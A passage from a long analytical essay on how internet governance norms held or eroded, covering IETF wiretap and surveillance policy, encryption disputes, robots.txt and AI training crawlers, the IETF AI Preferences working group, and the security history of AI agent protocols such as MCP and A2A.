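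Vermeer describes the US government as both the funder of the early research and a key first customer, without which the first working networks would have been a risky investment. In July 1975, according to the National Research Council's *Realizing the Information Future* (1994), ARPA handed management of the ARPANET to the Defense Communications Agency, which ran military communications. *Financial and Administrative Infrastructure for the Early Internet* credits the agency with maintaining the finances and administration that the network needed to function, although histories usually describe it as an enemy of innovation.

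The builders were also a small, exclusive group, and some called themselves an "old boys network". Outsiders couldn't connect to the ARPANET without ARPA's approval. The forced switch to TCP/IP in 1983 is hard to reconcile with governance by consensus.

"Erosion" still describes what happened to end-to-end design, one of the three founding norms. In the late 1980s most hosts could accept a connection from any other host, and today most can't, regardless of what engineers called the principle. But the norm held fully for only about a decade, between the adoption of TCP and the spread of firewalls and address translators.

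Openness changed less steadily. People could read and comment on the standards from early on, at least if they were on the network. But the general public gained the right to connect only in the 1990s, just as companies and states were gaining the power to restrict what people could do once connected. "Erosion" describes governance least well. Government contractors dominated the early bodies and company employees dominate them now, so the IETF did lose its independence from commercial employers, but it was never independent of powerful sponsors.

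The norms developed under the protection of a government that had its own reasons for paying, but that doesn't make the engineers insincere. Vermeer notes that officials mostly left design decisions to them, and the revolt of 1992 showed that they cared about their procedures.

### Refusing to design for wiretaps

The IETF's refusal to build surveillance into its standards is the norm that has best survived direct pressure from governments. It was not one of the original three norms, and it grew out of a longer fight over encryption.

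Until the 1970s, strong encryption in the United States was almost entirely a government matter. Academics with public funding then invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first meeting to exchange a key. The National Security Agency (NSA) feared losing its ability to read foreign communications. It failed to stop the funding, then tried to use arms-export rules against researchers. In 1979 it talked with universities instead, and the two sides agreed on a limited review of research.

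That agreement broke down as banks and online shops began to need encryption. The government classed strong encryption as a munition and generally blocked exports unless the product was weak or someone kept a spare key for the authorities. In 1996 a committee of the National Academies concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and the government dismantled most of the controls within a few years. Vermeer, who tells this history as a cautionary tale, points out that determined foreigners got strong encryption anyway. The weak "export-grade" versions remained an option in some standards, and attackers could still exploit them two decades later.

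In 1999 an IETF working group was designing a protocol for telephone calls over the internet. Some members asked whether it should support wiretaps, which telephone companies in many countries had to provide by law. Vermeer writes that the IETF denied a US government request. If he means this episode, the IETF's own account is less dramatic, because in it the question came from members of the group.

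The IESG opened a mailing list for the debate. Almost 500 people subscribed and about 50 of them wrote to it. The announcement, *The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept*, gave the best argument for cooperating, which was that if somebody was going to build wiretapping functions anyway, the IETF might build them more securely and make sure they left a record for auditors. At the plenary in Washington, 29 people spoke. Some held that governments have no right to wiretap, while others thought the people who understood the technology should do the work. Few spoke in favour of adding the features and many spoke against, but a sizeable part of the audience abstained.

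In RFC 2804, the IETF (2000) announced that it would not consider requirements for wiretapping when writing standards. It defined wiretapping by four conditions:

- The sender doesn't know that a third party is receiving the information.
- The recipients don't know either.
- The sender would normally expect only the recipients to see it.
- The third party is deliberately targeting the people involved.

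Under this definition, a recipient who forwards a private email is not wiretapping, because the recipient knows a third party will receive it. The definition covers legal and illegal taps alike, since laws vary by country and a protocol can't determine which taps are legal.

The IETF's reasons were practical. It wrote standards for the whole world and couldn't follow every country's laws. A hidden way in would make protocols more complex, which tends to create security flaws, and someone would have to protect it from criminals. Police could already tap unencrypted traffic with ordinary network tools, and the IETF knew of no design that would let them read traffic the hosts had properly encrypted. It took no position on whether wiretapping is wrong, because its participants disagreed.

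The IETF's refusal to standardise wiretapping was narrower than people sometimes suppose. It encouraged companies to publish their wiretapping designs so that others could look for flaws, and Cisco did so in October 2004. Fred Baker, who had chaired the IETF when it published RFC 2804, wrote Cisco's document with two colleagues and pointed fellow network engineers to it in *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged* (Baker, 2005). He wasn't being inconsistent, but his example shows that Cisco gave up little by following the norm, since it could decline to standardise wiretaps and still sell equipment that provided them.

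A harder test came in 2017 and 2018, when banks and other large companies wanted a way to keep decrypting traffic inside their own data centres under TLS 1.3, the new version of the web's encryption protocol. Many IETF participants worked for firms that had these companies as customers, and the companies had respectable reasons, such as detecting fraud. The working group never reached consensus on their proposals, and the companies took the idea to ETSI, a European standards body, which published its own variant.

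### From Snowden to encryption by default

In 2013, Snowden revealed surveillance on a scale that few engineers had planned for, and the IETF discussed it at a plenary in Vancouver that November. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) recorded the resulting consensus as RFC 7258. *IETF Issues RFC 7258 Declaring That Pervasive Monitoring Is An Attack* (Robachevsky, 2014) ties the RFC directly to Snowden's revelations.

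"Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack" (RFC 7258) defines pervasive monitoring as large-scale, indiscriminate collection of what people send or of information about it, such as who contacts whom. It calls this an attack in the technical sense that it defeats the intentions of the people communicating without their agreement, whatever the watcher's motive. A spy agency, a criminal and an advertising company can all use the same methods, so a protocol that lets a benevolent watcher in lets the others in too.

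The IETF went further in RFC 7258 than it had in 2000 with RFC 2804. In the earlier document, its two leading committees had only declined to add wiretapping requirements to its standards. In RFC 7258, the whole community agreed to change its designs to make mass surveillance more expensive. Anyone proposing a standard must now have a good answer if asked how they considered monitoring. RFC 7258 allows for exceptions, such as spam filters that need to read email, and acknowledges that the IETF doesn't control what companies deploy. The Register's *IETF plans to NSA-proof all future internet protocols* (2014) called it a small step down a long road, because engineers had designed nearly every layer of the internet in "a more innocent era".

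The web moved quickly to HTTPS, the encrypted version of its main protocol. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS carried about 30–45% of page visits in Chrome in 2015 and 95–99% by around 2020, after which growth nearly stopped. Much of the rest is visits to private pages, such as a home router's settings page. These pages rarely have the certificates HTTPS requires, because millions of homes use the same private address and no issuer can verify who owns it. On public sites alone, HTTPS carried nearly 97% of visits from Linux computers, 98% from Windows and more than 99% from Android phones and Macs.

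Even a few unencrypted visits are still a risk, because an attacker needs only one to send someone to a harmful page. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced on 21 October that Chrome now asks for permission by default before it makes an unencrypted connection. In an earlier trial limited to public sites, the median user saw less than one warning a week.

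Browser makers can enforce encryption in a way the IETF can't, because they decide whose certificates to accept. Users could edit the list of accepted issuers, but almost nobody does (Goodell, *The Forgotten Preconditions for a Well-Functioning Internet*, 2022), so website owners have to use issuers that the main browsers accept. In December 2026, Google gave the owners of some sites just over three months to replace their certificates (*Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, 2026). From 15 March 2027, Chrome will show a full-page warning on any site whose certificate depends on an older type of issuer key, as part of a faster move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

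It is hard to tell how much of the growth in HTTPS was due to RFC 7258. Google began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in 2014, the non-profit Let's Encrypt started giving away certificates in late 2015, and Chrome labelled all unencrypted pages "not secure" from 2018.

Encryption also suited the largest websites. It hides a page's contents from internet providers and spies along the path, but not from the website itself. An advertising company that sets a third-party cookie is at one end of an encrypted connection, so encryption protects its data from rivals. Farrell and Tschofenig listed intrusive but legal commercial data collection as a possible motive for monitoring, yet the companies that did most to spread encryption gave up very little of their own data collection. Goodell makes a similar point about encrypted domain name lookups, which keep local providers from altering the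 answers but let companies such as Google and Cloudflare see what many more people look up. *The Would-Be Technocracy* (2021) concludes more broadly that protocols alone can't protect human rights.

### Governments' demands for access

When a website uses HTTPS, the police can still get data from the site with a warrant. Many messaging and backup services now use end-to-end encryption, where only the users' own devices hold the keys, so the company can't read the data even if a court orders it to. Most recent demands for access have therefore concerned these services.

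In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted backups, reportedly including those of users in other countries. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from Britain the next month instead of building a way for the government to read them. The US director of national intelligence announced in August that Britain had dropped the demand, but by October news organisations were reporting a new order limited to British users.

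European Union governments spent more than three years on a proposal that could have forced messaging services to scan for images of child abuse, even in encrypted chats. After several governments objected to compulsory scanning, they agreed in late 2025 on a version that leaves it voluntary. The European Commission still aims for lawful access to encrypted data. In June 2025 it scheduled a roadmap on this for 2026 and new decryption tools for Europol, the EU's police agency, from 2030. Russia has acted more directly, blocking WhatsApp and promoting MAX instead.

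Governments have a serious case against end-to-end encryption. Democracies have long let the police open letters and tap telephones if a judge approves, and encryption removes that power though no legislature voted for that. The loss also affects victims. Companies sent 20.5 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the American clearing house for such reports in 2024, down from 36.2 million in 2023. Part of the fall comes from a new way of combining duplicate reports, but the clearing house also blames encryption. The 50 or so people who wrote to the IETF's mailing list in 1999 also had no mandate to decide how much the police should be able to see.

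The engineers reply that they can't build a backdoor that only honest governments can use. The IETF warned in 2000 that someone would eventually exploit any such weakness. In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into several telephone companies and reached systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Officials who had once criticised encryption then advised Americans to use encrypted messaging.

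The police can still break into a suspect's phone, plant a device in a room or ask one party to a conversation for the messages. These methods are expensive, so the police use them only in important cases. That is roughly what Farrell and Tschofenig wanted, since they aimed to make mass surveillance expensive rather than make all surveillance impossible. These methods help less when the police don't yet have a suspect, which is why the argument over scanning has been so bitter.

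### The common protocol and the free standards

Two other norms have needed much less defending. One is that every network on the internet uses the Internet Protocol. Goodell points out that no authority imposes this. Network operators decide which routes to accept from their neighbours, and the registries that hand out addresses can't force anyone to respect their records. Operators comply because a network that didn't would lose contact with the others. The other norm is the use of a shared root for the domain name system, which survived the end of US oversight in 2016 for a similar reason.

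Goodell sees drawbacks to this as well. The same pressure makes everyone accept whichever registries and certificate issuers the majority accepts, whether or not they are fair. It also protects outdated choices such as IPv4, which IPv6 was meant to replace. Engineers still can't retire IPv4 because too many hosts can be reached only through it.

The other norm is free access to standards. Anyone can read an RFC without paying or registering. The copyright notice on RFC 2804 lets people copy the text and publish explanations of it "without restriction of any kind", though they can't alter the document, and the permission is perpetual. The Internet Society paid for the editing at the time, so the IETF didn't need to sell copies as ISO did. If the IETF started charging now, readers could share the millions of existing free copies. Using a standard may still require payment, however, because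 the IETF allows patented technology and the patent owners may ask for royalties.

### When a party keeps a norm

A simple condition helps to explain why some of these norms held and others didn't. It is an illustration, not an established law, and all the numbers are invented. A party keeps a norm as long as

gain from breaking it < penalty + lost compatibility

The penalty includes fines, lost customers and damage to reputation. Lost compatibility is the cost of no longer working with everyone else.

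Suppose a browser maker is deciding whether to block third-party cookies by default, as the IETF asked in 1997. Leaving them on earns it $100 million a year from customers who advertise. About $5 million worth of users would leave in protest, but every website would still work. Because it would gain more than it lost, the browser maker breaks the norm. If it earned only $2 million from those customers, it would follow the norm.

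If a law added a $150 million fine and the regulator caught offenders half the time, the expected penalty would be 75 + 5 = $80 million, and the first company would still break the norm. It would comply only if the chance of a fine rose above about 63%, because 0.63 × 150 + 5 is roughly $100 million.

A network that leaves the common protocol has a different problem, because its customers may no longer be able to reach the rest of the internet. Suppose an operator has 10 million customers who each pay $20 a month, and a new protocol would let it charge them $2 more. If 3 million left because they lost that access, the operator would gain $14 million a month from those who stayed and lose $60 million from those who left. It therefore keeps the norm, even though nobody would fine it for switching.

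The result changes if the operator can put translators at its border for $5 million a month, so that nearly everything still works and only 200,000 customers cancel. It then gains $19.6 million and loses $4 million in subscriptions plus the $5 million, so leaving makes it $10.6 million better off. This is close to what happened to end-to-end design. Address translators and firewalls kept web pages and email working, so the people who installed them lost almost nothing, while most of the harm fell on developers of new protocols.

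The condition doesn't account for conviction. Many of the engineers who opposed wiretapping features in 1999 had nothing to gain from the decision, and a government may accept a huge economic loss to stay in power, as Iran's did. It is also easy to pick losses that fit an outcome we already know. The table applies the condition to six norms, subject to these limits.

| Norm | Who gained by breaking it | What breaking it cost them | Who could enforce it | Outcome |
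|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end design | Operators, equipment makers, customers wanting security | Little, since common applications still worked | Almost nobody; US regulators briefly, in part | Widely broken, partly restored by encryption |
| Blocking third-party cookies by default | Advertisers and browser makers that served them | A few privacy-minded users | Browser makers | Ignored in 1997; now kept in Safari and largely in Firefox, but not in Chrome |
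| No wiretapping features in IETF standards | Police, spy agencies, some equipment buyers | More complex and less secure protocols | The IETF, for its own documents | Held, though companies built the features separately |
| Encrypting web traffic | Anyone reading traffic on the path; sites avoiding the work | Browser warnings and lost visitors | Browser makers | Adopted almost everywhere after 2015 |
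| Using the common Internet Protocol | Promoters of rival protocols, states wanting more control | Contact with other networks | No single body; every other network | Held |
| Free access to standards | A publisher wanting sales income | Readers, who already had free copies | Anyone with a copy | Held |

Early timing, aligned business interests and law could each explain part of this pattern, but six cases are too few to separate their effects. An early start wasn't enough, because end-to-end design didn't hold even though it is about as old as the Internet Protocol, which did. It wasn't necessary either, since web encryption spread two decades after the web became commercial. But an early start may have helped the Internet Protocol by giving it time to become too hard to replace.

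The effects of business interests and law are just as hard to separate. Encryption suited the big websites, but it could spread only because the United States had lifted most of its export controls by about 2000. Apple had little to lose by blocking third-party cookies, and no law required it to. A better test would be a norm that the law requires and a dominant company has reason to resist. California's opt-out signal, which the law will soon require Chrome to offer, comes close.

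## robots.txt and the demand for AI training data

The browser makers ignored the IETF's cookie rule, but for decades the big search engines mostly followed another voluntary norm of the early web. Since 1994, website owners have used a text file called robots.txt to ask crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) to stay away from some or all of their pages. Search engines had a reason to comply because they needed the cooperation of the sites, which cooperated because search sent them visitors. AI developers want the same pages but send far fewer visitors.

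### Three lines that a crawler can ignore

Suppose news.example wants to keep GPTBot, the crawler that collects training data for OpenAI, out of its archive, except for some free articles. It publishes these lines at news.example/robots.txt:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/free/
```

A crawler that follows the norm first downloads this file and looks for rules under its own name. It then checks each address it plans to fetch against those rules and follows the longest one that matches. GPTBot would skip /archive/flood, which matches only the second line, but could fetch /archive/free/flood, which also matches the longer third line. A crawler may fetch any page that no rule covers, so GPTBot could also fetch the sports pages. A crawler with another name could fetch everything, because none of the rules apply to it.

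A robots.txt file can't stop a crawler that ignores it. The server sends the archive to any program that requests it, and a crawler can give a false name. In December 2025 a US federal judge dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had unlawfully bypassed an access control by ignoring robots.txt. He compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign.

Martijn Koster, a web developer in Britain, proposed robots.txt in February 1994 after a crawler overloaded his server. Crawler authors on a mailing list agreed on the format within months. They mainly wanted to protect servers from too many requests and were not much concerned with what a crawler's owner did with the pages afterwards. The file remained an informal convention for 28 years. Koster and three Google engineers then turned it into an IETF standard, RFC 9309, in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

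### What sites used to get in return

In September 2024 the Internet Architecture Board brought AI companies, publishers and civil society groups together in Washington to discuss how websites could opt out of AI. *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026; RFC 9969) summarises the discussion without naming speakers or claiming a consensus. Participants thought search crawling served publishers' interests at least partly, since sites gained traffic by appearing in the index. Several pointed out that AI training offers no such return and that AI products can take readers away.

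According to Cloudflare, in June 2025 Google's crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor Google sent to a site, while OpenAI's fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. These figures probably miss some visits from phone apps, and Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the issue because it sells tools for blocking bots, but these problems are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Search engines have also begun to send fewer people to websites. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of Google searches without an AI summary, but in 8% of those with one. Part of the gap may be because Google shows summaries for questions people can answer without clicking.

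Publishers have a real grievance because they pay for reporting that AI companies use to build products that may replace visits to the publishers' sites. AI developers reply that a model mostly learns general patterns from a page rather than storing a copy, and that nobody could negotiate with the owners of millions of sites. Restrictions pose the greatest threat to developers with little money, because the largest companies already hold huge collections of data and can pay for more.

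The workshop also pointed out that site owners state their preferences when a crawler arrives, but a trained model can't leave out one site's pages for a particular task. The developer of a general-purpose model can therefore honor a condition such as "no military uses" only by leaving the pages out of training altogether. A better file format won't solve this problem. Owners who learn about AI training too late also can't undo the training of earlier models on their pages.

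Robots.txt can also be edited only by whoever runs the site, so a photographer can't change the file of a magazine that prints her pictures. In its paper for the workshop, OpenAI described robots.txt as effective for some owners but incomplete, partly for this reason.

### How many sites object and how many crawlers comply

Restrictions spread quickly once site owners understood what the new crawlers were for. Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative examined 14,000 domains that supply common training datasets. In the year to spring 2024, robots.txt rules closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used dataset, and more than 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. More recently, IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* reported that 41.3% of the sites it crawled blocked CCBot, 38.5% blocked the crawler of ByteDance, TikTok's owner,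 and about 38% blocked GPTBot. IPTC is a standards body for the news industry, so its sample may not represent the whole web.

CCBot, the most widely blocked of the three, belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit that makes its archive of the web freely available. AI companies have trained many models on that archive, which explains the blocking, but academics also use it for research unrelated to AI products.

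Compliance is harder to measure because an outsider sees only a crawler's requests. Researchers at Duke University ran one of the few controlled tests, published in 2025. They made the robots.txt rules on their university's websites stricter in stages and, over 40 days, tracked 130 bots whose requests included a name. The bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. The experiment covered one institution, and some bots may have used another company's name.

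TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, reported that about 13% of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% two quarters earlier. TollBit benefits from alarming publishers, and its figure also depends on which requests robots.txt is meant to cover. When a person asks an assistant to read a page, several AI companies consider the request a human visit that robots.txt doesn't cover.

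That disagreement was central to a dispute in August 2025. Cloudflare set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, barred all crawlers in robots.txt, and then asked the assistant run by Perplexity, an AI search company, about their contents. The assistant answered in detail. Cloudflare said that when it blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, other crawlers posed as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that its assistant fetches pages only when users ask, and that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with another company's.

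*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests to more than 50 publishers' properties in 30 days. Of these, 0.15%, or 1.5 million, were for robots.txt, which is roughly 1,000 requests per property per day. A crawler needs to read the file only about once a day, however many pages it fetches, so the low percentage doesn't suggest that the crawlers failed to check it. It also doesn't show whether they obeyed it.

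### The group that had to define "AI"

Participants at the workshop agreed that the existing arrangements worked for nobody, because each AI company had its own crawler names and rules. One said that "robots.txt is broken and we broke it". They thought the IETF could usefully define a short vocabulary of preferences and ways to attach them to content. They also agreed to leave enforcement, auditing and ways to verify a crawler's identity out of that work, at least at first, even though lack of trust was one of their main complaints.

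The IETF chartered its AI Preferences working group in January 2025 with an August deadline. In June, IETF's *Progress on AI Preferences* (2025) expressed optimism that the group would finish close to that date. In September the group issued a last call, the final request for objections before a draft goes to the IESG. Several participants objected to the whole approach. IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) explains their argument that AI is a technique rather than a purpose. Search engines use AI to rank pages and browsers use it to translate them, so a publisher that refused "AI" might also be refusing uses it wanted.

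The group redrafted its terms around purposes at a meeting in Zürich that October. A month later the group was "back to square one", according to IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-written account that is less reliable than the official minutes. The new deadline was August 2026. By March the chairs were aiming for a "minimum viable product" and had removed the most disputed terms from the draft.

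Four terms caused most of the trouble.

| Term | What participants wanted | Draft of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated processing | Some wanted a catch-all so that sites could refuse uses nobody had foreseen; advocates for libraries, disabled people and free expression feared it would catch good uses too | No such term |
| AI training | Some wanted to cover every AI model; others wanted to spare tools such as spam filters | Covers generative models only |
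| Search | Publishers wanted links and short excerpts without AI summaries; search companies said they train models to produce their results | Links and excerpts but no summaries; allows training used only for search |
| AI use | Publishers wanted a say over pages that assistants fetch to answer questions; critics thought this gave them too much control over published information | Present, but still in dispute |

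Lila Bailey of the Internet Archive, a digital library, pointed out that the term "automated processing" would cover screen readers and captioning tools. Others replied that a preference isn't a ban and that nobody would use it against blind readers. But libraries and universities tend to avoid legal risk and might obey a preference even where the law lets them ignore it. In April some participants wanted the draft to list uses like screen reading and captioning, while others objected that it wasn't the IETF's role to write exceptions to copyright.

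IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record three days of talks. In one poll, participants favoured the broad definition of training, since a company could otherwise train a model for a harmless purpose and later use it to generate text. In another, they chose by 75% to 25% to remove the requirement that search excerpts be verbatim, to allow translation and text-to-speech. Publishers' advocates pressed for a term covering AI answers, which they said were replacing search traffic and sometimes garbled publishers' work into "Frankenstein recipes".

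*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), the group's September draft, returned to the narrower definition of training. A site that wants search visitors but not to supply training data can write "train-ai=n, search=y". Its preference about AI answers then remains unknown, and the draft doesn't specify what a company should do in that case. If two statements about the same file conflict, the more restrictive one applies, so a photographer's refusal embedded in an image would override the magazine's permission.

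The draft carries a notice that it does not reflect consensus, which means the group missed its August deadline. It was still the current version in late November. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the group had nearly settled "AI training", had provisionally agreed on most of "search", and was still arguing about AI use. Even with a finished standard, each company would decide whether to follow the preferences it receives.

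### Four companies go ahead without the group

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would support a simpler signal. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic had submitted it to the IETF that day as an individual draft, a type of document that anyone can submit and that has no formal standing. A site owner writes an ordinary robots.txt rule but puts "__usage_ai-training" where a crawler's name would go. Many crawlers can already read such a rule, and site owners no longer have to keep a list of every company's bots.

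According to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, Microsoft will honour the opt-out signal from 1 February 2027 and Google plans to do so early that year. Anthropic has begun work on it but has not given a date. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI calls the effort voluntary and promises support "in the coming months". Meta has made no commitment.

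The four companies are going ahead before the IETF has finished its discussion, as Google did with QUIC. Abu-Fadel reports that Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, called their approach "the antithesis" of the standards process. Springer also objected that a publisher's silence still counts as permission to train. Cooper thinks the signal could become the standard in practice whatever the IETF decides, because four of the largest search and AI companies back it.

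This is still more support than advertisers gave Do Not Track. The AI companies may be more willing because they have less to lose by honoring the signal. At the workshop, one AI company said there was plenty of text to train on even if many sites opted out. Competition for web content has since moved towards pages that assistants fetch while answering. The new signal mostly doesn't cover those pages, although Google will also apply it to some answers from its Gemini assistant and Microsoft is adding a separate preference for them. Cooper regrets that the companies didn't add an equally simple way for sites to accept search but refuse training, since Google and Microsoft run nearly all of web search.

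Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages advertising for independent publishers, found a larger gap: the four companies haven't promised to avoid buying pages from other firms' scrapers or taking them from Common Crawl. A site that wants to be sure its pages stay out of training data therefore still has reason to block CCBot, even though this also keeps them from researchers who rely on Common Crawl.

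### Blocking, payment, licences and law

A site can block crawlers as well as ask them to stay away. Its server, or the company that delivers its pages, can refuse their requests, usually by recognising their names or IP addresses. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Cloudflare now blocks training crawlers and AI agents by default on pages with ads, for domains that joined after 15 September 2026, but still allows search crawlers. About a fifth of all websites use Cloudflare, so this default may have more effect than anything the IETF publishes.

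Blocking gives publishers real control over crawlers that identify themselves, but it does the most damage to openness. It shuts out archives that identify themselves honestly but can miss crawlers that pose as people using browsers. In August 2025 Reddit began to bar the Internet Archive from most of its pages because AI companies had been collecting Reddit posts from the archive's copies. Future historians will lose those pages even though the archive wasn't training a model. *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026) defends automated access as a way to find, preserve and analyse information. In 2023 Noble's organisation, the EFF, still saw some use in a signal for AI training, and it distinguished illegal scraping from scraping that is merely rude.

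Websites could admit more crawlers by charging them instead of blocking them. In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing a system that uses the web's previously unused error code 402, "payment required". When a crawler requests a page, the server replies with the code and a price. The crawler can repeat the request with an agreement to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money for the site. At a tenth of a cent per page, a billion pages would cost $1 million. A large AI company could easily afford that, but a university research group couldn't, and nor could Common Crawl, which often collects more than two billion pages in a month. Charging crawlers would therefore make the web much less open to anyone who studies it at scale, even though it would stay open to human readers.

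News Corp licensed its content to OpenAI in 2024 in a deal reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, but a cooking blog can't negotiate a deal like that. Really Simple Licensing, a scheme that a group of publishers and web companies launched in 2025, lets any site link from robots.txt to standard licence terms, including a price. It could let small sites bargain together, as songwriters do through collecting societies. But a crawler can ignore these terms as easily as any other line in the file unless a court will enforce them.

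Law can draw distinctions that robots.txt can't. A 2019 European Union directive lets anyone analyse works they can lawfully access, including for AI training, unless the owner has opted out. For web pages, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Universities, libraries and museums doing scientific research keep that right even if the owner objects. Most of the largest American and European AI companies have signed an EU code of practice that commits them to respect machine-readable preferences. These measures give a voluntary signal some legal weight without closing the web to scholars, although the directive doesn't require sites to unblock scholars' crawlers.

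American courts have relied on the older and vaguer doctrine of fair use. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The decision concerned books, so it gave website owners little guidance about robots.txt.

Competition law addresses a different weakness, most publishers' dependence on Google. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority now requires Google to let publishers withhold their pages from AI search features and model training without a penalty in ordinary results, according to Search Engine Journal. Google has begun to offer a switch for whole sites, and has until March 2027 to offer one for individual pages. Google promises in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* not to use the choice in ranking ordinary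 results, but notes that sites that opt out will get no visitors from its AI features. These sites may also lose visitors from ordinary results if readers stop at the AI answers and don't scroll down.

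## Protocols for AI agents and who controls them

The crawlers that robots.txt addresses only read pages, but AI agents can also send email, change files and buy things. In an agent, a language model chooses the steps towards a goal and carries them out through other software. An agent protocol gives agents a common way to reach tools, data, users or one another. Anthropic released the most widely used one, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024, and Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025. Both companies later handed their protocols to a foundation, but a few people and firms still make the main decisions about MCP.

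### One request through MCP

Without a shared protocol, someone has to write a separate connector for every pairing of an AI application and a tool. Ten applications and 100 tools would need 1,000 connectors. If they all support MCP, each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of 110.

Suppose a woman in New York asks an AI assistant whether she needs a coat. The model has no current weather data, but the assistant is connected to an MCP server, a program that offers tools, run by a weather service. Following the steps in the documentation from Model Context Protocol (2026), the assistant first asks the server what tools it has. The server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. The assistant makes this list available to the model, along with the tools from any other servers it uses. The model picks the weather tool, and the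 assistant sends the server a request that contains these lines:

```
"method": "tools/call",
"params": {
  "name": "get_weather",
  "arguments": { "location": "New York" }
}
```

The server looks up the weather and returns the text "72°F and partly cloudy." The assistant passes it to the model, which tells the woman she can leave her coat at home.

The model contacts the server only through the assistant, so the assistant can show the woman each request and let her refuse it. This matters more when a tool deletes files or spends money. But *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, only recommends that a person always be able to refuse, so an assistant that runs every request without asking still complies.

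### How A2A differs

MCP connects an agent to a tool, while A2A lets one agent hand work to another. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that A2A treats the other agent as opaque. That agent doesn't reveal its tools, memory, model or plans, whereas an MCP server lists its tools.

Suppose a travel agent program needs a driving route from another company's agent. It fetches that agent's "card", a file at a fixed address on the company's website that lists the agent's skills and gives instructions for reaching it and logging in. It then sends a message asking for a route to the airport that avoids tolls. The second agent opens a task with a unique ID and reports when the task is under way, needs more information or is finished. It returns the route as an "artifact". To find the route, the second agent may call several MCP servers, which the first agent never sees.

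The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei uses A2A to connect its phone assistant, Celia, with the agents inside apps. WeChat is connecting to phone assistants the same way, so people can ask an assistant to start a WeChat call.

### The cost of adding security later

The fullest comparison between these protocols and the internet's is *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026). Its first conclusion is that security neglected early in agent protocols will become harder to add as more people use them.

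The early internet's designers mostly trusted its users and gave security a low priority. In 1989 Steve Bellovin pointed out that TCP/IP had no way to verify the sender's address on a packet. An attacker could pose as a trusted machine and, in some cases, run commands on another. Engineers designed fixes for this and other weaknesses, but the fixes spread slowly.

| Addition | What it does | How far it has spread |
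|---|---|---|
| HTTPS (standardised in 2000) | Encrypts web traffic | Half of the most popular sites still didn't use it by default in 2017 |
| DNSSEC (2005) | Lets a resolver check that a domain name's address is genuine | Less than 10% |
| RPKI | Lets networks check who may announce a route to a block of addresses | Reached 50% only recently |
| IPv6 (1998) | Provides longer addresses | About half of users, by Google's count |

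Bucknall and colleagues divide the obstacles into practical and economic ones. HTTPS certificates used to cost money and were hard to install. DNSSEC has more of a collective problem, since domain owners gain little from signing records when few resolvers check them, and resolvers gain little from checking when few owners sign. IPv6 fits their argument less well than the other three because it shows that protocols are hard to replace, not specifically that they are hard to secure.

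For MCP, Bucknall and colleagues suggest measures like the ones that helped HTTPS spread. These include free tools for scanning servers and automatic warnings when an agent connects to an unverified server. Big companies and government agencies could also require certification, much as the US government required encryption on federal websites.

MCP has already had to keep a weak method of registering applications so that existing software would still work. In March 2025 it added OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. The first version relied on applications registering themselves with servers they had no prior connection to. Many developers found this hard to build correctly, and in one study that Bucknall and colleagues cite, 96.6% of the servers tested had a flaw in it. MCP moved to a different method in November 2025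 but kept the old one as a fallback.

A second dispute concerned servers that run on the user's own computer. In April 2026 the firm OX Security reported that MCP's official software kits take a command from a settings file and pass it to the operating system without checking it. Anyone who can alter the file can therefore run any program. One proposed fix would have allowed only verified servers to start. Anthropic replied that MCP relies on these files being trustworthy and that each application's developer has to protect them. The reply is partly reasonable, because someone who can edit files on a computer can often do other damage too. But the proposed fix would have changed how every existing local server starts, and such a change becomes harder as more servers are built.

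Bucknall and colleagues claim that the conditions exist for MCP to develop a security deficit like the internet's, but they don't claim to have shown that it already has one. MCP also had a better start in some ways than TCP/IP, whose designers had no ready-made encryption for a public network. MCP could use HTTPS from its first day and added OAuth within four months.

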